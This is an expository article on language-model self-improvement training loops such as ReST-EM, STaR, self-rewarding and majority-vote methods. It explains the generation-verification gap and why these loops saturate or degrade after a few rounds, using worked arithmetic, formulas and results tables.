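# Saturation and degradation in language-model self-improvement loops

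## How a self-improvement loop works

A self-improvement loop is a training procedure in which a language model generates outputs, and developers use some signal to score or select them and then train the model on the result. They repeat this cycle, called a round, with each new model. Developers use these loops mainly because a model can produce many candidate answers quickly and at low cost, while human experts write good training examples slowly. Most loops stop improving the model after a few rounds, and many then make it worse.

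*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-improvement loop as one that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the results of the last. The definition even allows an outside teacher model, a test suite or a separate reward model, provided that nobody has to intervene once the loop is running.

### One round on a mathematics question

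Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The answer is 24, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, and adding one to each exponent and multiplying the results gives 4 × 3 × 2. The solutions differ because sampling is random. Twelve end in 24, fifteen end in 18 (the result of missing one factor of two), and five end in other numbers.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop called ReST-EM. It runs on MATH, a collection of competition problems with 7,500 training questions and a known answer to each. The model writes 32 solutions to each question, and a program compares every final answer with the known one. If twelve are correct, the program discards the other twenty, and at most ten of the twelve go into the training set. Without this cap, easy questions, whose solutions are nearly all correct, would crowd out the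 hard ones. The researchers then train the model on the solutions kept from all the questions, and the new model starts the second round by answering the same questions again, 32 times each.

The check covers only the final number, so a solution that reaches 24 through bad reasoning also passes. A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that *STaR*, an earlier loop of the same kind, stops improving when the model stops solving new training problems. To address this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked it for reasoning that leads to that answer.

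Both groups restart every round from the original pretrained model to guard against overfitting. Progress carries over only through the training data, because a better model writes better solutions for the original model to learn from. Other loops continue from the previous round's model, so changes to the weights accumulate, including unintended ones.

### Turning selected answers into a better model

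The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model an input *x* with a target output *y* and adjust the weights so that each token of the target becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Rejection sampling means drawing many answers, keeping those that pass a filter and fine-tuning on them, as in the example above.

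Rejection sampling learns from successes only. Preference optimisation also uses the failures: it pairs a solution ending in 24 with one ending in 18 and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second. The standard version is DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically a copy from before training. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

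$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the margin between the two answers counts, so the loss can fall even while both become less probable.

In reinforcement learning, each of the model's answers receives a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward answers more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is close to rejection sampling. According to Singh and colleagues, the difference is that standard reinforcement learning keeps updating the model and samples each new batch from the latest version, whereas their loop samples a whole round's data from one frozen model.

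Left alone, reward maximisation can carry a model a long way from where it started. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, that is, a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the current model and the reference. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The ideal solution to the penalised problem has a closed form, given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

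$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward *r*. DPO is derived from the same formula, so it includes the penalty implicitly.

In the divisor question, correct solutions start at 12 out of 32, a probability of 0.375. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for correct answers, the formula raises this to about 0.62. If the developers then make the improved model the new reference and run a second round, the probability rises to about 0.82, the same as after a single round with β halved. A penalty whose reference changes every round therefore limits how much the model changes per round, but not how much it changes in total. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO with a fixed reference, while the loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026)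 resets the reference to the current model each round, so using a reference model can restrain training quite differently from one paper to another.

### Where the signal comes from

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that training loops differ mainly in where the evaluation comes from. The basic division is between verifiers and judges. A verifier is a mechanical check, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a comparison with a known answer. A judge is a language model that scores answers, and its scores may be wrong.

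ReST-EM and STaR use known answers as the signal. Most tasks have no answer key, so a loop for those tasks needs a substitute.

One substitute is the model's own judgement. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) have the model write four responses to each prompt and then grade them from 0 to 5 against a written rubric covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They average three gradings per response, pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, discard pairs with equal scores and train with DPO. The resulting model writes and grades the responses in the next round, so its grading changes along with its answers. On the divisor question, such a loop improves only if the model can spot the missing factor of two in a solution it has just written.

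Agreement among answers is even easier to obtain. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which is treated as correct. A sample earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning uses 32 of the samples. For the 32 divisor solutions, the pseudo-label would be 18, so fifteen wrong solutions would earn 1 and the twelve right ones would earn 0.

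The same vote can be used with other training methods. Huang and colleagues used it in 2022 to choose solutions for supervised fine-tuning, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with DPO. The signal and the training method are separate choices, so a failure caused by one may not appear in a loop that shares only the other.

A loop can also use the model's confidence as the reward, without a vote. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, so training concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured. This effect is known as sharpening.

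Some loops use written principles to judge answers, which suits questions without a single right answer, such as how to respond to a dangerous request. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces human labels for harmful outputs with a short list of principles. The model critiques and revises its own answers, and is then fine-tuned on the revisions with supervised learning. Next, a language model picks the best of several responses according to principles drawn from the list, as described in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024).

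ReST-EM and the voting loop of Zuo and colleagues take their questions from existing problem sets. Yuan and colleagues use a separate, fixed model to write new prompts, mostly from human-written examples. Other loops write their own questions and fit them to what the model can currently solve. In R-Zero (Chen and colleagues), a challenger and a solver start from the same base model, and the challenger learns to pose problems at the edge of the solver's ability. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar alternation between the two roles for questions that require a search engine. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) keep the question writer frozen and use the solver's scores to select which tasks enter the training pool. Because writing a question does not establish its answer, every loop of this type also needs one of the other signals.

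| Signal | Example | What the loop trains |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Singh and colleagues | The original model, afresh each round, by fine-tuning on correct solutions |
| Model as judge | Yuan and colleagues | The previous round's model, by DPO; it is also the judge |
| Agreement | Zuo and colleagues | The current model, by reinforcement learning |
| Confidence | *Why Self-Rewarding Works* | The current model, by a variant of DPO |
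| Written principles | *Constitutional AI* | An assistant, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning |
| Self-written questions | *Dr. Zero* | Question writer and solver in alternation |
| Self-written questions | Deng and colleagues | The solver only |

Chen and colleagues rank the signals by reliability. Proof checkers come first, then tests and other execution feedback, then learned judges, with the model's confidence and self-agreement last. They present the ranking as a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

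### The resemblance to iterated amplification

The idea of training a model on the output of a stronger process built from the model itself predates these loops. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as iterated amplification, for tasks too hard for a person to perform or judge. A human expert *H* splits a question into subquestions, passes these to copies of a model *X* and combines the replies. The human and the copies form a composite system, written Amplify^H(X). Supervised learning then trains *X* to predict the composite's answer directly. As *X* improves, the composite improves too and provides better targets for further training.

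For the divisor question, *H* might ask one copy for the prime factorisation of 360 and another how many divisors a number has if its prime factors have exponents 3, 2 and 1. Neither copy needs to be able to solve the whole problem. After training, *X* can answer the original question in one pass.

Self-improvement loops share a two-part structure. Sampling many answers and then filtering, voting on or critiquing them yields better output than a single pass but takes more compute. Training then distils that output into the next model, which produces it in a single pass. Christiano and colleagues called their method, iterated amplification, very similar to Expert Iteration, the method behind game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, in which search improves a player's moves and the player learns to imitate the result. Singh and colleagues also relate ReST-EM to Expert Iteration, though it uses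 random sampling instead of tree search. In all of these methods, progress depends on the amplified output being better than the plain output. For self-improvement loops, researchers measure that advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is how much the average quality of the model's answers rises when they are filtered or reweighted using a judge's scores.

Most self-improvement loops put the same question to the model many times instead of decomposing it. A vote over those attempts can only return an answer that the model already tends to give. Decomposition can reach answers that no single attempt would have produced, because it assembles them from parts.

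Most loops also lack the human who splits questions and weighs replies in iterated amplification. That method has no external objective, so the human's way of doing these tasks defines a good answer. A loop with an answer key can use the key instead. A loop that relies on the model's own judgement or agreement has neither a key nor a person, so its standard of quality comes from the model it is changing. The only human influence in such a loop comes from what people prepared beforehand, such as the 3,200 human-written examples with which Yuan and colleagues began.

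The 2018 amplification experiments had no human in the loop either, which limits how much the comparison favors amplification. A hand-coded algorithm split up the problems in five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei said they expected later versions to include feedback from people.

### Measuring progress

Two scores recur throughout this literature. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. On the divisor question pass@1 is 12/32, or 0.375. For pass@4 one might compute 1 − (1 − 0.375)⁴ = 0.85, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that this shortcut underestimates on average. Its unbiased estimator, for *n* samples of which *c* are correct, is

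$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which gives 0.87 here. A benchmark score averages this over all questions. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large *k* stays put, the model has become more dependable on questions that it could already sometimes solve, without coming to solve new ones. The label pass@1 itself needs some care: Zuo and colleagues average over 16 random samples in their main experiments but use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, in some of their analyses.

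Saturation means that further rounds bring no gain, as when accuracy over successive rounds is 40, 47, 49 and 49 per cent. Degradation means that further rounds make the model worse than it was at its peak. A model that scores 40, 47, 49 and 45 per cent has degraded, even though it is still better than it was at first. Collapse is sudden and severe degradation, such as a drop from 49 to 6 per cent. A loop can saturate on one measure and degrade on another. Chen and colleagues also use the term "diversity collapse" for loops in which the model writes its own questions and those questions become less varied. This can happen while accuracy still looks good.

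All of these terms refer to rounds, and a round has no standard length. Zelikman and colleagues use 40 gradient steps (single updates of the weights) in the first round and 20 per cent more in each later round, so the sixteenth has about 616. The "three iterations" of Yuan and colleagues consist of one pass of supervised fine-tuning on human-written seed data and two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs. At their batch size of 16, one pass through those pairs takes roughly 250 and 430 steps. Zuo and colleagues measure training in episodes, using between 10 and 80 depending on the size of the benchmark, and the model that produces the votes changes throughout training.

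A round is one refresh of the loop's data, and a step is one update to the model's weights, so a number of rounds can't be converted into a number of steps. Training also accumulates differently from loop to loop. After three rounds of ReST-EM, the model is still only one fine-tuning run away from the original, while in the loop of Yuan and colleagues, each round of DPO builds on the last. A loop that peaks at round three in one paper may therefore have had more or less training than one that is still improving after several hundred steps in another.

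## Why gains shrink after two or three rounds

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the generation-verification gap as its central measure of self-improvement loops, and researchers can measure this gap before any training. In the paper's experiments, the gap falls almost to zero within a few rounds, and the gains stop at the same time.

### The gap and the gain from one round

Let *f* be a model that gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f*(*y* | *x*), and let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of its answers over all questions. For mathematics problems, quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so *J* is accuracy. A judge *g* scores each answer, and a rule converts the score into a weight *w*. In rejection sampling, *w* is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for scores below it. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, *w* is exp(score/β).

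Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each question again sum to one, gives the reweighted model:

$$f[w_g](y \mid x) = \frac{f(y \mid x)\, w_g(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} f(y' \mid x)\, w_g(x,y')}.$$

In this notation, the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

In a loop that relies on the model's own judgement, *f* and *g* are the same model.

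Training then produces a new model, $f_{t+1}$, that imitates the reweighted version of $f_t$. Adding and subtracting the quality of the reweighted version splits the gain from the round into two parts:

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) = \big(J(f_t[w_g]) - J(f_t)\big) + \big(J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t[w_g])\big).$$

The first bracket is the gap. The second is the training error, meaning the difference in quality between the new model and the target it was supposed to imitate. If that difference is at most ε in either direction, then

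$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \mathrm{gap}(f_t, g) - \varepsilon.$$

Large language models usually imitate their training data well, so ε tends to be small and the gap matters most. The gap is positive only if the model's answers to the same question vary in quality and the judge tends to score the better ones higher. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, the gap is zero under any judge.

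### A worked example

Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time on every question, and its judge passes 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass, so the training set is 64 per cent right, a gap of 24 points over the model's own accuracy. If the new model imitates this set perfectly and the judge's pass rates stay the same, the training set is 83 per cent right in the second round and 93 per cent right in the third. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 80/30, or about 2.7, so under these assumptions accuracy keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

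The gap still shrinks, from 24 points to 19 to 10, because there are fewer wrong answers left to remove, so shrinking gains don't prove that the judge is failing. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, the relative gap rises from 40 to 52 to 58 per cent. If a loop instead stalls at 64 per cent accuracy, about a third of its answers are still wrong, and its judge can no longer tell them from the right ones.

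That can happen even if the judge never changes. The example assumes that the judge's errors are independent from round to round, so if it accepts a wrong answer once, it will probably reject it the next time. Suppose instead that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The first round is unchanged, but the new model produces only answers the judge already accepts. They all pass in the second round, so accuracy stays the same.

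| Accuracy (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors independent across rounds | 40 | 64 | 83 | 93 |
| Same verdict on the same answer every time | 40 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Large models seem closer to the second row. When Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts on each answer from judges in one model family, the larger judges gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers.

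### The stall in practice

The main experiment used Qwen-1.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, at sizes of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The models answered GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each model then judged the answers by writing a short justification followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the researchers trained it on the answers that passed, using 2,000 gradient steps per round. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. On the harder MATH problems, the loop stalled within four rounds.

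These gaps were small from the start. The 7B model started at 53.2 per cent accuracy with a gap of 4.1 points, and the 72B model at 74.6 per cent with a gap of 3.6 points. If all questions were equally hard, the 7B figures would mean that the judge passed right answers only about 1.2 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 2.7 times in the worked example.

The method of judging also affects how quickly the gap closes. In multiple-choice judging, the model writes no justification, and the score is the probability it gives to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". For the 7B model, this produced a larger initial gap of about 7 points, but the gap dropped to near zero after one round, so a large initial gap doesn't guarantee improvement over many rounds. Song and colleagues explain that multiple-choice scores push accuracy on individual questions to an extreme in one round, while written verdicts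 raise accuracy slightly on most questions.

Some of the first-round gain came from learning the benchmark's required answer format rather than from judging. After one round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models exceeded their starting accuracy plus the gap, which the inequality allows because it gives only a minimum. The difference between strict and lenient scoring disappeared after that round. Published curves that show a big first jump and then a plateau may therefore overstate both the early improvement and the later slowdown.

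Song and colleagues also paired generators and judges of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. For a given generator, the gap grew with the size of the judge, but it shrank when a larger generator was paired with the same judge, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the same holds when a model gets stronger through training, each successful round makes judging harder, and the gap narrows unless judging improves as fast as answering. The model's answers also became less varied over the rounds, which left the judge with less to choose from.

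### Modelling the slowdown

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the slowdown with differential equations. The "solver" is the model answering once, and the "verifier" is the same model choosing the best of several attempts. The paper measures both by their uncertainty, $U_s$ and $U_v$, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the answer, so lower is better. The gap between them is $G = U_s - U_v$.

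The model assumes that the gap drives improvement in both:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad \alpha > \beta \ge 0.$$

Here *t* is training time in epochs, and *E* is a function of the gap that equals zero when *G* is zero and grows with it. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $dG/dt = -(\alpha-\beta)E$. If a straight line, $E \approx kG - b$, approximates the function, the solution is

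$$G(t) = \left(G_0 - \tfrac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t} + \tfrac{b}{k}.$$

The solver's uncertainty follows the same exponential curve towards a limit:

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \tfrac{b}{k}\right).$$

Every epoch closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, so most of the improvement comes early. A larger initial gap also leads to a better final result.

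Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training of Phi-4-mini, a model of about 4 billion parameters, on questions from MATH and GSM8K. The fits had R² values above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. During this training, accuracy on the training questions rose from 30 to 45 per cent on MATH and from 73 to 89 per cent on GSM8K. The good fit is a weak test, though, because a curve with a free starting point, rate and limit will fit almost any series that drops quickly and then levels off. Even in the first row of the worked example, where the judge does not get worse over time, errors shrink by a nearly constant factor in later rounds, so a failing loop is distinguished by where its curve levels off.

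The equations are least reliable on that point. The permanent gap of *b*/*k* in the formula comes from the straight-line approximation. Under the original assumptions, *E* reaches zero only when *G* does, so the gap should keep closing. If *E* were *G*², for instance, the tangent line at the starting point would predict that the gap stops at half its initial size, while the exact solution goes to zero.

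Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, because sharpening lowers it whether or not the favoured answers are right. Uncertainty and accuracy were closely correlated in most of the experiments, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH they were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about +0.17 where the theory requires a strongly negative one. Part of the gap also comes from how the verifier selects answers. It picks the answer with the lowest uncertainty per token among those that score above a threshold, so a gap would tend to appear even if the scores were meaningless.

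At 1 billion parameters, the fitted rate α was 146 for a model with only basic fine-tuning and 16 for one that had already been through reinforcement learning. This comparison does fit the idea of a limited supply of improvement, some of which earlier reinforcement learning seems to use up.

### Tasks with little or no gap at the start

Some loops have little or nothing to gain even in the first round. Song and colleagues tested models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, reasoning that recognising a correct fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. The largest Qwen-2 model (72B) answered 41 per cent correctly, and its gap was 0.3 points with one threshold and slightly negative with another. None of the Qwen-2 models reached a gap of 1 point.

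*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows that the gap between recognizing a fact and stating it changes during training. The researchers taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After each epoch, they tested whether the model could state each fact and whether it could tell a true version from a false one. Across the models, recognition came first, and the gap usually closed with more training. When training switched to unrelated facts, the ability to state the original ones collapsed, while recognition held up better. The gap can therefore open and close depending on how often and how recently a model has been trained on a fact, and an average over a whole benchmark may hide it.

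The same pattern appeared in much larger commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50 per cent of the time, but when judging scores it accepted 80 per cent of correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. By the worked example's arithmetic, a judge with those rates would raise accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent in one round.

That figure is probably far too optimistic for a real loop. The researchers made the false scores by altering true ones, whereas a loop's judge has to catch the model's own mistakes, which the model is more likely to find plausible. A loop also has nothing to select if the model recognises a fact but never produces it. Davidson and colleagues define a separate measure for self-improvement, based on answers sampled from the model itself, but they ran no loops. They also found that after a fact changed, models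 often accepted both the old answer and the new one, so a judge of this kind could let outdated answers through. The near-zero gaps on Natural Questions still hold for the models and multiple-choice judging that produced them, but they do not show that loops can never improve factual recall.

In Sudoku, by contrast, checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Yet when Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles, they found substantial gaps only among the largest. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 1.7 per cent with a gap of 5.5. Size was not enough on its own, as Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B both had slightly negative gaps. The researchers suggest, after seeing the results, that most models have seen plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but very little Sudoku. A loop depends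 much more on how well the particular model can check an answer than on how easy the check is in theory.

### How much an answer key adds

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, ICML 2026) used Knights and Knaves puzzles to measure how far a loop falls short of training with correct labels. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is who. Each puzzle has one solution, and more people make it harder. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests went up to eight.

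The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers labelled an answer right if at least 60 per cent of the verdicts were favourable and wrong if at least 60 per cent were unfavourable, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers. For comparison, they also tested what they call oracle supervision, in which they labelled the model's answers with an answer key instead of its own verdicts.

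The experiments tested four strategies: a single round, repeated rounds, a curriculum that moved on to puzzles with four or five people, and revision. In revision, the judge criticises the model's answer and the model tries again. An answer that goes from rejected to accepted supplies a training pair. The table compares results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that started at 31.0 per cent, with the closest matching run that used an answer key.

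| Strategy | Own judgement throughout (per cent) | Answer key in the last round (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| One round with revision | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Two rounds | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Three rounds | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| Curriculum | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Repeated rounds gained 9.7 points, then 2.6, then 0.8. The last gain is doubtful because it is the best result from four settings of the judge's threshold, and the other three ended below the second round's score. Qi and colleagues report a shortfall of 8 to 13 points against oracle supervision, but they compare every strategy, including the single-round ones, with a two-stage result of 53.3. In the table's matched comparisons, the shortfall is 4 to 10 points.

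The judge became considerably better after one round, which does not fit easily with a simple decline. The researchers tested it on 50 right and 50 wrong answers to training puzzles. At first, the 4B model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round, it accepted 31 right and only 9 wrong. By the calculation in the worked example, a judge this good should have raised accuracy on two- and three-person puzzles from 71 to 89 per cent in the second round, but accuracy rose only to 74 per cent.

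One possible explanation is that the test pooled answers from different puzzles. A judge that favours answers to easy puzzles would do well on such a sample, but it wouldn't help choose between two answers to the same puzzle, which is the choice DPO learns from. Imperfect training and a sample of only 100 answers could also explain part of the difference. In any case, pass rates averaged over questions predict the next round's gain poorly.

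More parameters help within the Gemma family, but model size alone does not predict how well a loop will work. The 1B version of Gemma accepted 16 of 50 right answers and 15 of 50 wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent at the best threshold and fell at the other three. With revision, the 12B version rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent in one round. It reached 53.6 with an answer key, so the loop achieved nearly nine-tenths of the available gain. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than the 4B Gemma model, but it rose only from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent, while it reached 30.6 with the answer key.

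Gains were also smaller on problems other than the puzzles. Training the 4B model on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a broad collection of reasoning problems, raised its score on MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH, from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent.

### What a zero gap leaves open

A model can still have more to learn when the gap is zero. After two rounds of judging itself, the 4B Gemma model gained less than a point from a third such round, but about nine points when the third round used an answer key instead. After three self-judged rounds, it solved 44 per cent of puzzles in a single attempt and 79 per cent at least once in 32 attempts, so its samples included right answers that the judge was failing to pick out.

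The gap is also an average, so gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Suppose a model is right half the time on every question. On half of the questions, its judge passes 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and on the other half it does the reverse. Filtering raises accuracy to 80 per cent on the first group and lowers it to 20 per cent on the second, so the overall gap is zero. Training on the first group alone would still gain 30 points there. A small set of labelled answers would be enough to tell the groups apart. Song and colleagues point out that developers can even use such a set to correct a judge that tends to score worse answers higher, by reversing the weighting.

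Changing the method of judging can turn a negative gap into a positive one. For Qwen-1.5 14B on GSM8K, one form of multiple-choice judging produced a gap of −5.6 points, while written verdicts gave +1.8 and a knockout tournament between answers +3.2. Combining methods often helps too. With Qwen-2 7B, keeping only answers that passed three different checks gave a gap of 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single check. The prompt also matters. Qi and colleagues found that changing the instructions raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy in judging Knights and Knaves answers from 68 to 90 per cent.

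Given this sensitivity, the claim by Song and colleagues that small models cannot improve themselves calls for some caution. They report that gaps for models such as Qwen-2 0.5B are zero or negative under nearly all judging methods. But their GSM8K results for that model include gaps of +4.6 and −6.6 points under two settings of the same multiple-choice method, and small positive gaps under the written and tournament methods.

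Developers who have an answer key for even a sample of questions can find out why the loop has stalled by filtering the model's current answers with the key and measuring the gap again. If the gap is clearly positive, the judge is the bottleneck, and better judging or outside labels should restart progress. If it is still close to zero, the model's answers to each question are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and no judge can help. The loop then needs different questions, or a way to produce answers that the model does not yet give.

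## Training on answers checked against a known solution

Loops that compare each final answer with a known one still stall, often within three or four rounds, and some then get worse. A biased judge cannot be the main reason, because the comparison gives an almost perfect signal.

Most of the evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The scores no longer matter much, but the experiments show causes of failure that are hard to see in a loop with an unreliable judge.

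### Gains by round in the early loops

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, which wrote one solution to each question. In one task, the model added two numbers of up to five digits, and each round drew 10,000 sums from a pool of 50,000. With hints for the sums it got wrong, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent in the first round, and the model kept improving for many rounds. After sixteen rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5 per cent. Wrong working almost always led to a wrong total on this task. On the GSM8K word problems, 36 rounds raised accuracy only from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent.

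Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between setting a target and fitting a model to it. Let $A_t(x)$ be the chance that the model $p_t$ answers training question *x* correctly. The target $q_t$ is the model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions, so $q_t(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)/A_t(x)$ for a correct *y* and zero otherwise. Fine-tuning then looks for the model $p_{t+1}$ that gives solutions drawn from $q_t$ the highest average log-probability. If it succeeds, then

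$$\sum_x \log A_{t+1}(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{q_t(y \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\log\frac{p_t(y \mid x)}{q_t(y \mid x)}\right] \;=\; \sum_x \log A_t(x).$$

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second holds because $p_{t+1}$ fits the target at least as well as $p_t$ does. The average log accuracy on the training questions therefore cannot fall. This guarantee assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit, and it covers only training questions that the model solves at least some of the time.

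A third loop also trains on wrong answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 20 or 30 solutions per question from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, paired right ones with wrong ones, and trained the model on the pairs with a modified form of DPO. Each round started from the previous round's model and used the same questions. ARC-Challenge, in the table below, is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

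| Accuracy (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

The fact that fewer errors remain to be fixed explains only part of this pattern. On GSM8K, the four rounds removed 39, 18, 14 and 3 per cent of the errors remaining at the start of each round. On MATH, the third round removed about 1 per cent of the errors, even though the model was still getting four-fifths of the test questions wrong.

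A shortage of wrong answers to learn from cannot explain every case of shrinking gains either. The shortage did occur on ARC-Challenge, where the number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000. But on MATH, the gains shrank even though every round had about 75,000 pairs.

Several rounds worked better than one large round. On GSM8K, doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave an accuracy of 74.8 per cent, compared with 78.0 after two ordinary rounds. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison on MATH with PaLM 2-L, the larger of their models. One round with three times as many samples reached 40.3 per cent, while the ordinary loop reached 41.0 in its second round and 41.9 in its third.

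### Too few right answers to learn from

By the end of training on GSM8K, STaR's training set included solutions to only 25 per cent of the questions. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint can raise this share if the model can then work out how to reach that answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, hints raised the share of questions in use from 70 to 87 per cent and accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 per cent. On GSM8K, solutions written with hints covered only 0.5 per cent of the questions, and accuracy was 10.7 per cent with hints and 10.1 per cent without them.

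Singh and colleagues found at least one right solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH questions. Solving the rest by sampling more takes a lot of compute. If the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, doubling the samples from 32 to 64 raises the chance of getting at least one right answer from 28 to 47 per cent.

Unsolved questions cannot explain every plateau, though. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to each question's pool of right answers, so every question had at least one, but the fourth round still gained only half a point.

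A question can also stop being useful because the model keeps solving it in the same way. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this while training Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH for nine rounds of 500 gradient steps. Each round continued from the previous model and used 32 solutions per question. Their measure of exploration, pass@K-S, is the share of questions for which *K* samples include at least *S* different correct solutions. Ordinary pass@k is the case where *S* is 1.

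Their measure of exploitation, Reward@K-S, is the share of questions for which the *S* highest-reward solutions are all correct. It is informative only if the reward depends on more than the final answer, so they trained a process reward model, which scores each line of a solution, and added its score to the answer check.

On MATH, exploitation kept improving, while exploration rose at first and then declined. With the answer check alone, the loop scored 23.0 per cent on pass@1, compared with 17.0 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the human-written solutions. On pass@32 it scored 57.2 per cent, below the 60.8 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning. Other researchers call this kind of trade-off self-improvement reversal. Adding the process reward model raised pass@32 to 62.6 per cent but hardly changed pass@1.

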